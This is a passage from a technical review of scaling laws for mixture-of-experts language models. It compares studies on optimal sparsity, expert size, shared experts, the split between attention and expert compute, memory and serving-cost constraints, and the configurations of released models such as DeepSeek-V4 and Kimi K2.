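The difference arises mostly because their main calculation fixes the number of tokens, not the number of FLOPs. A trillion-parameter model with 20% of its parameters active uses over six times as much compute per token as Kimi K2. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues account for this by replacing the token count with the budget divided by the active size. With their constants, the best active share for a trillion-parameter model is then about 3% at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 8% at 3 × 10²⁴ and 14% at 3 × 10²⁵. The best sparsity again falls as the budget grows, even though this law has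 a different form and comes from different runs.

Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, dispute that the best level of sparsity depends on model size. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, with active shares from roughly 9% to 58%. At both sizes, loss was lowest with an active share of about 20%. They suggest that Abnar and colleagues got a different result because their large models were undertrained. Abnar and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters on budgets of 10²⁰ FLOPs, whereas Li, Lo and colleagues used 9.1 × 10²⁰ for their 2-billion-parameter models and 2.8 × 10²¹ for their 7-billion-parameter models.

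The undertraining is real, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. Li, Lo and colleagues tripled the budget when they moved to the larger model. A larger size lowers the best active share and a larger budget raises it, so the two changes partly cancel. Both fitted laws, solved for these sizes and budgets, come close to the measured shares:

| Total parameters | Budget (FLOPs) | Law of Abnar and colleagues | Law of Zhao and colleagues | Measured by Li, Lo and colleagues |
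|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| 7 billion | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 12% | 14% | 20% |

The laws predict a decline at 7 billion parameters that the experiment did not find. However, the loss curve is so flat there that using 20% instead of the predicted best share raises the loss by only 0.002 to 0.005 nats, which an experiment with two sizes could easily miss. A constant 20% is therefore a reasonable rule for a model of a few billion parameters whose budget grows in step with its size. It is a poor guide for a trillion-parameter model on a budget like Kimi K2's, where the law of Zhao and colleagues gives 8%.

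### What a generalisation theory predicts

The worst-case bound of Zoubeirou a Mayaki on the error of an MoE learning a smooth function has three terms. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, it is:

error ≤ N_act^−ρ + N_act/D + R/D

The first term is the approximation error, the part of the function that a network with this many active parameters cannot represent. The exponent ρ is twice the smoothness of the function divided by the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of directions in which the data really varies. Zoubeirou a Mayaki estimates that dimension at about 23 for a collection of simple children's stories and 45 for general web text. The second term is the estimation error, which comes from fitting N_act parameters to limited data.

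The third term is the price of routing. When a router picks K of E experts for one token, it has at most (2.718 × E/K)^K possible choices. The bound has to allow for every pattern of choices across a whole text, so it takes the logarithm and adds it up over the tokens and blocks:

R = blocks × tokens in the text × K × ln(2.718 × E/K)

The number of experts appears only in R, so within this bound extra experts can only increase the error. In Zoubeirou a Mayaki's experiments on small models, the loss rose with the routing term, as the theory predicts, when the layer had at most 8 experts for each active one. With larger pools the pattern reversed. At 4 active experts, going from 16 to 64 experts cut the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes the reversal to experts specialising, which a worst-case bound does not account for.

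The bound also gives a best number of active experts, assuming each expert keeps its size:

K ∝ [D/(P + blocks × tokens in the text × ln(2.718 × E/K))]^(1/(1+ρ))

P is the number of parameters in one expert, summed over all blocks, and K cannot exceed E. With a smoothness of 1 and a dimension of 45, ρ is 0.044, so the number of active experts should grow about ninefold when the data grows tenfold. The number of experts in the pool matters only through the logarithm. Because the formula omits unknown constants, a developer can use it to see how K should grow, but not to choose between 4 and 16 active experts.

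Under the bound, the best number of tokens and the best number of active parameters grow at nearly the same rate as the compute budget increases. With ρ at 0.044, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by only 5% for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas in the joint law with 32 experts it falls steeply.

Zoubeirou a Mayaki tests the theory against the optimal allocations that Ludziejewski and colleagues published, plotting tokens per active parameter against the number of experts. The ratio rises with the number of experts at every budget, about fourfold from 1 to 32 experts at 10²¹ FLOPs, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki considers this consistent with the theory.

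The bound gets the direction right but cannot explain a fourfold change in the best split. Only its routing term, R, depends on the number of experts, and R is far too small to have that effect. For a model with 16 blocks, 321 million active parameters and one of 32 experts running, on texts of 1,024 tokens, R is about 73,000, or 0.02% of the estimation term.

The theory's exponents do not match the published values either, so Zoubeirou a Mayaki multiplies the predicted data exponent by a correction that grows from 1.28 for a dense model to 1.97 for 32 experts. The correction comes from the same data it is meant to explain, so it does not predict the drift.

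## How the compute spent on each token is divided: expert size, shared experts and attention

Choosing the number of active parameters and training tokens uses up the FLOPs budget, but the active parameters can still be divided in different ways among a few wide experts or many narrow ones, shared experts that run on every token, and attention. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three models that each used about 3.0 billion FLOPs per token on a budget of about 10²⁰ FLOPs. Their losses were 2.102, 2.125 and 2.226, while repeated runs of a single design differed by only about 0.005. Under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, closing the gap between the best and the worst would take about 3.5 times the budget.

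### Expert size

Tian and colleagues varied expert size in models of six sizes. They started with 64 routed experts per layer, each as wide as the model, and ran two of them on each token along with one shared (always active) expert. They then split the experts into smaller ones, up to 512 routed experts an eighth as wide, and ran proportionally more of them to keep active and total parameters constant. As the experts shrank, the loss fell and then rose, with the lowest loss at a granularity of about 12 at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs (by their count).

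At G = 12 on Tian and colleagues' scale, each expert is a sixth as wide as the model. The same expert has a granularity of 24 under Krajewski and colleagues' definition. Krajewski and colleagues had reported that smaller experts kept helping up to a granularity of 16, which is only 8 on Tian and colleagues' scale. This conversion alone removes most of the apparent conflict between the two results, though Tian and colleagues also point to differences in learning rates and sparsity.

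The two groups still disagree about larger budgets. In Krajewski and colleagues' results, the best granularity rises with the budget because they count the router's compute. The FLOPs formula that Tian and colleagues use omits the router. In their models at G = 12, the router would add about 11% to the active expert parameters at a width of 384 and 3% at a width of 1,280. Counting it would favour larger experts in the small models, so their best granularity would probably also rise somewhat with the budget.

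The loss changes little when G is near its optimum. Tian and colleagues fitted a law, covered in a later section, for the compute that an MoE saves over a dense model. By that law, with one in 32 routed experts active, a model at G = 2 needs about a third more compute than one at G = 12 to reach the same loss. At G = 4 it needs about a tenth more, and at 8 or 16 about 1% more.

The best expert size also depends on how well the router spreads tokens. When Tian and colleagues cut the weight of the balancing loss from 0.01 to 0.001, the best granularity fell to between 6 and 8, and the models got worse overall. They argue that a weak router cannot distribute tokens properly among hundreds of specialised experts, so fewer, broader experts work better. Small experts also increase the time chips take to exchange data, which matters when the budget is cluster time.

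*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with total and active parameters held roughly constant. In a model of width 384, the best experts were an eighth as wide as the model, with 16 of 256 active. In a model of width 1,024, they were a quarter as wide, with 8 of 128 active. Doubling or halving these expert widths raised the loss by 0.2% to 1%.

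Zhao and colleagues asked the same question in terms of the number of active experts, G. They varied G from 1 to 20 per token while holding total and active parameters constant, so using more experts made each one narrower. The loss fell and then rose, and they modelled it as eG + f/G, where e and f are fitted constants. This expression is lowest at G = √(f/e), or 6.78, and they conclude that about seven active experts is best for any model size and any amount of data. The form of the expression guarantees that conclusion, because model size only multiplies it and data size does not affect it, though they chose the form after fitting different sizes separately. They note that DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B use 8 or 9 active experts. The expression is 4% above its minimum at 9 experts and 52% above it at 18.

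The table puts the results in the same units to show where the studies differ. The last column uses Tian and colleagues' definition. The row for Zhao and colleagues assumes the proportions of their typical models.

| Study | Best expert width, relative to the model | Active experts, including shared | Granularity G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 1/6 | 18 | 12 |
| Tian and colleagues, weak balancing | 1/4 to 1/3 | 9 to 12 | 6 to 8 |
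| Liew and colleagues | 1/8 to 1/4 | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 |
| Wan and colleagues | about 1/3 | 9 | 5 to 6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 1/2 | 7 | about 4 |

Wan and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They always used nine experts, one of them shared, and varied the expert width while adjusting the rest of the model to keep its compute and parameter counts constant. The loss varied by less than 0.5%, and the best width was close to the narrowest they tried, so the optimum may be narrower still. Sarkar and colleagues define G in yet another way. They split the experts without running more of them, so a higher G also means fewer active parameters, and their values do not belong in the table.

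The real conflict is between the top and bottom rows, whose best expert widths differ threefold. Zhao and colleagues used one peak learning rate throughout, whereas Tian and colleagues tuned it to the budget, but this probably does not explain the gap. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that doubling the numbers of active and total experts while halving their width hardly changes the best learning rate or batch size, although the test used a model with only 10 million active parameters. A difference in routing balance is a more likely explanation, since weak balancing shifted the best width in the direction that would explain the gap, but nobody has tested this across the two setups. When the router balances tokens well, the best-supported expert widths are between an eighth and a quarter of the model's width.

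### Shared experts

A shared expert learns from every token in the training text, so it can handle what all tokens need and leave the routed experts to specialise. But it takes a place the router could have filled with an expert suited to the token.

Tian and colleagues gave their models 256 routed experts, ran 12 experts per token, and replaced routed experts with shared ones until 10 of the 12 were shared. The loss was again U-shaped as the number of shared experts rose, and models with none usually did worse than models with a few. The best number was 2 of the 12 for budgets up to 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1 of the 12 for larger budgets, so they advise developers of large models to use a single shared expert. The evidence that the best number falls with budget is weak, because they list a model with two shared experts at only one of the six sizes.

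Zhao and colleagues found a much higher optimum, with 31% of the active experts shared, and again found that it does not depend on model or data size. However, any share between 13% and 31% gives a loss within 0.001 nats of the best, which means one or two shared experts out of seven active ones. The two studies therefore disagree about the optimum, but a single shared expert is acceptable under both, at least in layers with around seven active experts.

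The fraction of a layer's expert compute used by one shared expert depends on expert size. It is a seventh in a layer with seven active experts and an eighteenth in a layer with 18. Li, Rothermel and colleagues do not require shared and routed experts to be the same width, and their experiments support putting all the shared parameters into one network. A developer who uses narrow routed experts could then choose the shared fraction separately. The granularity result of Tian and colleagues is harder to interpret because they made a third of the active experts shared throughout that sweep, more than they recommend based on their later experiment.

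A dense layer extends the idea of a shared expert by running all of its parameters on every token. Tian and colleagues replaced the first one, two or three layers of 60-layer MoEs with dense layers that used the same compute, and the loss hardly changed. The best number of dense layers was zero at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and two or three at 3 × 10²⁰. They still recommend the change because it reduces the total parameter count and avoids routing in the early layers, where it tends to be least balanced.

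### Experts against attention

The remaining compute in each block goes to attention. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, measured the best ratio r of expert FLOPs to attention FLOPs. Their models ran three experts per token, one of them shared, out of 17, 33, 65 or 129. Sparsity, counted as the share of idle experts, therefore ranged from 82% to 98%. For each of six model sizes, they fixed the compute per token, the number of layers and the number of attention heads, then moved compute between the two parts, trying ratios from 0.2 to 1.5. The best ratio followed a power law in the training budget:

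r = α × C^β

α = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ × (1 − S)^−1.23

β = 0.24 × (1 − S)^0.21

The exponent β is 0.167 at 82% sparsity and 0.109 at 98%, so a budget ten times larger multiplies the best ratio by 1.47 and 1.29 respectively. The paper describes C in one place as compute per token, but the law gives ratios within the tested range only if C is the total training budget. The table converts the law into attention's share of the compute.

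| Budget (FLOPs) | Best r, 82% idle | Attention share | Best r, 98% idle | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.57 | 64% | 0.63 | 62% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.22 | 45% | 1.03 | 49% |
| 10²² | 2.64 | 28% | 1.70 | 37% |
| 10²⁴ | 5.68 | 15% | 2.82 | 26% |

A simple model shows why the ratio would change. Suppose one part of the loss falls as attention compute to the power −p, and another part falls as expert compute to the power −q. At the best split, one more FLOP lowers the loss equally in either place, which makes (expert compute)^(q+1) proportional to (attention compute)^(p+1). If p is larger than q, expert compute has to grow faster than attention compute, so a growing share goes to the part whose loss falls more slowly. Li, Jiang and colleagues reverse the sign of this exponent in their appendix derivation, but they fitted the law to measured losses, so the mistake does not affect it.

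Their way of choosing the measured optima is a bigger problem. When the best ratio fell as the budget rose, contrary to what they expected, they treated the fall as noise and used a slightly worse point, provided its loss was within 0.001 nats of the best. Some of the smooth upward trend therefore comes from this selection rule. The rule also shows how flat the loss can be near the optimum. They also built the ratio into a full loss formula, but its printed constants include a floor of 13.7 nats, higher than the 11.8 nats from guessing evenly across their vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much a wrong ratio would raise the loss.

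Tian and colleagues found that the exact attention share matters less, although Changxin Tian is an author of both papers. Giving attention 30% to 40% of the FLOPs was best or close to it, and performance changed little between 20% and 50%. With 95% of experts idle, the power law also gives shares of 30% to 40% for budgets between roughly 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. The two papers disagree at the small budgets where both groups ran their experiments. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs the power law puts attention above 60%, outside the range Tian and colleagues tested. For large runs, about a third is a reasonable starting point, and the case for going much lower at 10²⁴ FLOPs rests on an extrapolation of three orders of magnitude.

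### Choosing the whole architecture at once

Studies that vary one choice at a time assume that the choices do not interact, and Tian and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their work. Wan and colleagues tried to optimise all the choices together. To make comparisons fair, they fix three quantities in each one: FLOPs per token M, active parameters N_act and total parameters N_tot. They consider it valid to pick the model with the lowest loss at a given number of FLOPs per token, but say that this hides differences in how much storage the parameters need. For example, the three models at the start of this section use the same FLOPs per token, but two have 9.9 and 10.0 billion total parameters and the third has 5.3 billion.

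M is larger than 6 × N_act because it includes attention's parameter-free multiplications, which use a lot of compute at a context length of 8,192 tokens. The best design at 10²⁰ FLOPs has 388 million active parameters and trains on 30.6 billion tokens, so the usual rule, 6 × N_act × D, accounts for only 71% of its budget.

With the budget, the token count and eleven structural choices such as the number of layers and the expert width, the problem has 16 dimensions. Trying six values of each would take 2.8 trillion runs. Wan and colleagues cut it down in steps:

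1. They fitted power laws for the best M and D at each budget, with M growing as C^0.54 and D as C^0.46. This removed two dimensions.
2. They fixed several choices outright, including 288 routed experts with 8 running plus one shared. Three equations linking the remaining quantities then left four free: M, N_act, N_tot and the model's width.
3. They found that changing the width hardly alters which combinations of the other three do best. In 144 runs covering ten combinations, the loss at the middle of the possible widths had a correlation of 0.98 with the lowest loss at any width.

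That third finding let them split the search into two stages. They first compared combinations of M, N_act and N_tot at only the middle width, in a grid of 216 models, and then searched for the best width for the combinations that performed best. They trained more than 670 models in all, at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

The best ratio of total to active parameters rose slightly with the budget, from 19 to 22, and the loss changed by less than 1% anywhere between 18 and 25. The best ratio of FLOPs to active parameters fell from about 10.7 to 8.1. Since ordinary matrix products take 6 FLOPs per active parameter, the share of compute spent on attention's parameter-free operations fell from 44% to 26%. This result, from a separate group using a different method, supports the direction of the shift away from attention that Li, Jiang and colleagues reported.

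Wan and colleagues also measured the range of widths that keep the loss within 0.1% of its minimum, and found that this range widens as the budget grows. They advise developers to choose the shape carefully in small experiments, where a poor width can distort a fitted law, and say that large runs can use widths that suit the hardware. The advice is sensible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. A 0.1% difference in loss is about 0.002 nats, less than half the variation they saw between identical runs, so the edges of the range depend on the fitted curves. The best width also grows with the budget, so the range could widen in absolute terms without widening relative to the best width.

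Their search is also less complete than the paper's title suggests, because they took the numbers of total and active experts from earlier work, with budgets near 10²⁴ FLOPs in mind, and did not optimise them for the budgets they tested. The other studies disagree on these numbers, among other things.

### Why the ratio of experts is not enough

Many scaling laws describe an MoE layer by the ratio of total to active experts, so that 8 of 128 and 16 of 256 count as equivalent. Liew and colleagues tested this by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and fitting the loss:

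L ∝ N_tot^−0.052 × E^0.023 × K^−0.018

If only the ratio E/K mattered, the last two exponents would cancel. They do not quite, and doubling both E and K at the same total size raises the loss by about 0.35%. This alone is weak evidence, since separating E from K improved the share of variation explained only from 98.3% to 98.5%. But in follow-up training runs at several model sizes and token counts, using 8 of 128 experts consistently beat using 16 of 256.

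The reason lies in how parameters add up. For a model with n blocks and width d, whose experts are a quarter as wide as the model, their formulas give:

N_tot = n × d² × (4 + 0.75 × E)

N_act = n × d² × (4 + 0.75 × K)

If attention has 4 units of parameters and each expert has 0.75, a model that activates 8 of 128 experts has 100 units in total and 10 active, so 10% of its parameters are active. With 16 of 256 experts, the total is 196 and 16 are active, or 8.2%. Attention's share of the total falls from 4% to 2%. To keep the same total with twice as many experts, the developer has to reduce the depth or width of the whole model.

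This is compatible with the finding that many small experts beat a few large ones. Liew and colleagues hold the experts' width relative to the model constant here, whereas the granularity experiments make experts narrower as their number increases, which keeps the active and total parameters unchanged.

Liew and colleagues compared the models at a fixed number of tokens, not fixed FLOPs, and this matters because the model with 8 of 128 experts uses about 22% more compute per token. On a fixed FLOPs budget, the model with 16 of 256 could train on 22% more text. Under the joint law at 10²⁰ FLOPs, that much extra text lowers the loss of a 32-expert model by about 0.9%, which is more than the 16-of-256 model's 0.35% penalty. The ranking could therefore reverse for a developer limited only by training FLOPs. Liew and colleagues advise developers limited by memory and serving cost to use as many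 total parameters as memory allows, keep the number of experts low, and run as many of them per token as the serving budget permits.

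## Limits on memory and on the cost of serving the model

If only training FLOPs are limited, the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues predicts that more experts are always better, up to the 32 per layer that they tested. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the best 32-expert model under this law has 59 billion parameters, which take up 118 gigabytes at two bytes each, too much for an 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Serving the model also takes memory and FLOPs. Ludziejewski and colleagues add these requirements to the allocation problem one at a time, and they don't all change the best number of experts in the same direction.

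### A ceiling on stored parameters

With a cap of M on total parameters, the problem becomes:

minimise L(N_act, D, E) subject to 6 × N_act × D = C and N_tot ≤ M

Take a budget of 10²² FLOPs and a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which holds 12 billion parameters. At this budget the compute-optimal model is too big for the card whatever the number of experts, so the lowest loss comes from filling the card. For 4 experts per layer, the steps are:

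1. With one block for every 64 units of width, N_tot = 100,514 × d + (4 + 9E) × d³/64. Setting this to 12 billion with E = 4 gives a width d of about 2,658.
2. N_act = 100,514 × d + 13 × d³/64 = 4.08 billion.
3. D = 10²²/(6 × 4.08 × 10⁹) = 408 billion tokens.
4. The loss is 1.364 + 0.539 + 0.250 = 2.153.

| Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
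| 1 | 12.0 billion | 139 billion | 12 | 2.160 |
| 2 | 7.2 billion | 231 billion | 32 | 2.154 |
| 4 | 4.1 billion | 408 billion | 100 | 2.153 |
| 8 | 2.2 billion | 747 billion | 335 | 2.157 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,100 | 2.167 |
| 32 | 0.67 billion | 2.5 trillion | 3,800 | 2.184 |

The 4-expert model does best and the 32-expert model does worst, although the latter does best when only FLOPs are limited. Fitting 32 experts on the card requires shrinking the active part to 0.67 billion parameters, and training on more tokens doesn't make up for the smaller size. The dense model would need about 12% more FLOPs to match the 4-expert model, which uses only a third of the dense model's compute per token when served.

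The lower rows are the least reliable. None of the runs used to fit the law had more than about 73 tokens per active parameter, and Ludziejewski and colleagues report that the fit got worse for heavily overtrained models.

### A test at 1.1 billion parameters

Ludziejewski and colleagues tested the claim by training three models with the same total number of parameters and the same FLOPs. The token counts below are from two of the matched sets of runs.

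| | Dense | 2 experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Active parameters | 1.1 billion | 709 million | 426 million |
| Width and blocks | 1,664 and 26 | 1,408 and 22 | 1,152 and 18 |
| Tokens at 5.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 8 billion | 12.5 billion | 20.7 billion |
| Tokens at 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 12 billion | 18.7 billion | 31.0 billion |

Over a range of training lengths, both MoEs reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model was trained past its compute-optimal token count. They also use 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model to generate text.

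The advantage is small and does not last as the budget grows. At the smaller budget in the table, the joint law predicts losses of 2.666, 2.652 and 2.641. It also predicts that the dense model catches up with the 4-expert model at about 45 billion tokens, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The experiment therefore shows an MoE beating a dense model of the same stored size only at one small size and within a limited range of budgets.

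Developers who have spare FLOPs but no more memory can also run the same blocks several times on each token. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) extends the joint law to these looped models. Each extra pass adds less than the one before, and the total gain approaches a limit. This limit is higher for sparser models because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. At the same training compute, a looped MoE with 1.3 billion total parameters matched an ordinary MoE with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests, but it used more compute per generated token.

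### The cache of past tokens

A model generates text one token at a time, and its attention layers need information about every earlier token. To avoid recomputing it, the chip keeps two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for each past token in each block. This store is the KV cache. With ordinary attention it holds 2 × T × blocks × d numbers for T tokens, and the memory condition becomes:

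N_tot + 2 × T × blocks × d ≤ M

The cache can be as large as the model. For the 12-billion-parameter dense model above, 16,384 cached tokens take up about 15 gigabytes, so the two no longer fit on the card together. The dense model has to shrink to 6.8 billion parameters, but the 4-expert model only to 9.0 billion. The MoE shrinks less because the cache depends on width and depth, not on the number of experts, and an MoE is narrower and shallower than a dense model of the same total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that MoEs start to beat dense models at smaller sizes as the cache gets longer.

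Newer attention designs need a much smaller cache of keys and values. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 4 sets of keys and values for 32 sets of queries, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if every set of queries had its own keys and values. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two V4 models needs 10% of its predecessor's cache for a text of one million tokens. For models like these, cache size is a weaker reason to use experts.

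### Charging for lifetime use

Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or 2 FLOPs per active parameter. If one budget has to cover training and the D_inf tokens that the model will process over its lifetime, the constraint is:

6 × N_act × D + 2 × N_act × D_inf = C

Dividing by 6 × N_act gives D + D_inf/3 = C/(6 × N_act). Every three tokens served reduce the number of training tokens by one, whatever the size of the model, so serving 200 billion tokens reduces it by 67 billion. With the cache included, this reduction is 27% of the tokens the dense model on the 24-gigabyte card could otherwise train on, compared with 12% for the 4-expert model and 7% for the 8-expert model.

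| Experts | Loss, parameters capped | Loss, cache included | Loss, cache and 200 billion tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.160 | 2.172 | 2.192 |
| 2 | 2.154 | 2.166 | 2.178 |
| 4 | 2.153 | 2.164 | 2.171 |
| 8 | 2.157 | 2.166 | 2.170 |
| 16 | 2.167 | 2.175 | 2.176 |
| 32 | 2.184 | 2.189 | 2.190 |

With the cache included, 4 experts is still best, but its lead over 8 is halved. With the served tokens included, 8 is best. The differences between neighbouring rows are often smaller than the law's typical error of 0.004 to 0.006 nats, so the table supports using a few experts rather than one or 32 but doesn't show whether 4 or 8 is better.

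Lifetime use also changes the best split between size and tokens. Without a memory cap, the earlier condition gains one factor:

μm/N_act^μ = (1 + D_inf/3D) × νn/D^ν

The more tokens the developer expects to serve, the smaller the model should be and the longer it should train.

Developers may also have a model attempt the same question many times, which makes small models even more attractive. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each model a fixed allowance of FLOPs for every token of an answer. With the allowance that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten. They added a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla law and fitted it to 106 dense models with up to 901 million parameters. The best models were much smaller than Chinchilla's rule suggests and were trained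 on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. They did not test MoEs.

### The best number of experts by budget and memory

Ludziejewski and colleagues tabulate the best number of experts for the memory of a consumer graphics card, one H100 chip and a server with eight H100s. They allow for 16,000 cached tokens and two bytes per number.

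| Training budget (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The best number of experts rises with memory and falls with the budget. A model that fills the memory has a fixed total size, and Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity then falls as the budget grows, which holds here too. At 10²³ FLOPs, the dense model on the 24-gigabyte card trains on 2.4 trillion tokens. Its data term is then only 0.20, while its model term is 0.50, so the extra tokens that experts would allow help little. The law gives losses of 2.058 for the dense model, 2.061 for 2 experts and 2.071 for 4.

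The table should be read with some caution, since the largest run behind it used 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the bottom row extrapolates the law by a factor of nearly 2,000. In the top-left cell, the published constants give a slightly lower predicted loss for 32 experts (2.289 nats) than for 16 (2.293 nats), but the 32-expert model would have over 400 tokens per active parameter, well outside the data.

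Many developers also now use less than two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-V4 stores its routed experts in four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, and Moonshot trains *Kimi K3* from fine-tuning onwards to work with four-bit weights. At that precision, a 24-gigabyte card holds as many parameters as a 96-gigabyte card does at two bytes, so the best numbers of experts in the first column would move towards those in the second.

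Ludziejewski and colleagues summarize their analysis with a rule of thumb. An MoE with E experts, for E up to 8, beats a compute-optimal dense model with the same total number of parameters if it trains on E times as many tokens. For example, if a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters is compute-optimal at 8 billion tokens, a 2-expert model of the same total size should beat it with 16 billion tokens, and a 4-expert model with 32 billion.

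The rule compares models that use different numbers of FLOPs. In this example, the 2-expert model uses 29% more FLOPs than the dense one, and the 4-expert model uses 54% more. Ludziejewski and colleagues chose the larger token counts to be conservative, since their law predicts that the MoE also outperforms the dense model at equal FLOPs. They stop at 8 experts because they do not trust the law for highly overtrained models. The rule also assumes the developer has the extra text, and it applies only to dense models trained for their compute-optimal length. A dense model that trains for much longer can overtake the MoE.

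### When serving cost is measured in dollars

An earlier study reached a less favourable conclusion about experts because it measured serving cost in money instead of FLOPs. Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a server answers many requests at once and that each request needs its own cache. The memory left over after loading the model limits the number of requests:

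requests at once = (total chip memory − model size) / cache per request

Idle experts do no arithmetic, but they take up memory that could hold other users' caches. If a model takes up 200 gigabytes on eight 40-gigabyte chips, 120 gigabytes are left for caches. A version with fewer experts that takes up 100 gigabytes leaves 220, so the same chips can serve nearly twice as many requests at once. Yun and colleagues found from timings on eight A100 chips that the cost per token rises roughly in proportion to total parameters.

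Compute-Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Pretraining compares MoEs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts and dense models, all trained on 2.5 billion to 20 billion tokens, and fits a law for the loss. For a fixed training budget, more experts gave a lower loss but a higher serving cost. If the developer can spend more on training, models with 4 or 8 experts have the lowest loss among those that cost the same to serve, because with half as many experts the rest of the model can be about twice as large and train on twice the text. However, reaching a given loss this way took 2.5 to 3.5 times as much training compute as with more experts.

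As a compromise, they prefer to keep 16 or 32 experts but make the model much smaller than the loss-optimal size and train it on more tokens. On the same training budget, an overtrained model with 8 or 16 experts matched the loss of the best 4-expert model at about half the serving cost. They recommend a 16-expert model at 16% of its loss-optimal size when serving cost matters most, and a 32-expert model at 30% when quality matters most.

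The loss in quality that Yun and colleagues call marginal is small in nats but equivalent to losing a substantial share of the training compute. Under the joint law at 10²¹ FLOPs, shrinking a 16-expert model to 16% of its best size raises the loss by 0.06 nats, as much as cutting the training budget by nearly half. Shrinking a 32-expert model to 30% of its best size is equivalent to cutting the budget by about a quarter. Their figures are for budgets of around 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly fifty times the largest run they trained.

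The two studies disagree about the number of experts because one counts lifetime FLOPs and the other counts the memory each request needs. An MoE does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, so counting FLOPs favours more experts, while counting memory favours fewer. The memory argument is weaker on large systems, where many chips share one copy of the experts. For example, Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators. If all 2.8 trillion parameters take four bits each, the weights take up about 22 gigabytes per chip across 64 chips, which leaves most of an 80-gigabyte chip free for caches.

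### What developers of released models chose

Released models have far more tokens per active parameter than any compute-optimal rule recommends. The table covers the two DeepSeek-V4 models, Moonshot's *Kimi K2* and Kimi K3, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three Trinity models in Arcee AI's *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and two SK Telecom models from the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The FLOPs are 6 × N_act × D.

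| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | FLOPs | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not in the announcement | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 670 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
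| A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 300 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 11,000 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3,300 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 10,000 |

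At budgets of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the laws in earlier sections give a best ratio of between 2 and 40 tokens per active parameter. Even the lowest ratio in the table is six times the top of that range. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and images, which would roughly double K2's ratio.

SK Telecom gives the clearest explanation. For A.X K1, its engineers multiplied 1,024 H200 chips by 75 days and an expected speed per chip to get a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and then consulted published scaling laws. They write that the design puts inference throughput and "knowledge density" ahead of strictly compute-optimal training. They also cite throughput for A.X K2, which has 256 routed experts instead of 192 and the same 33 billion active parameters. Compute, rather than a lack of text, limited its token count, since they had about 16 trillion candidate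 tokens and enough compute to train on only half of them.

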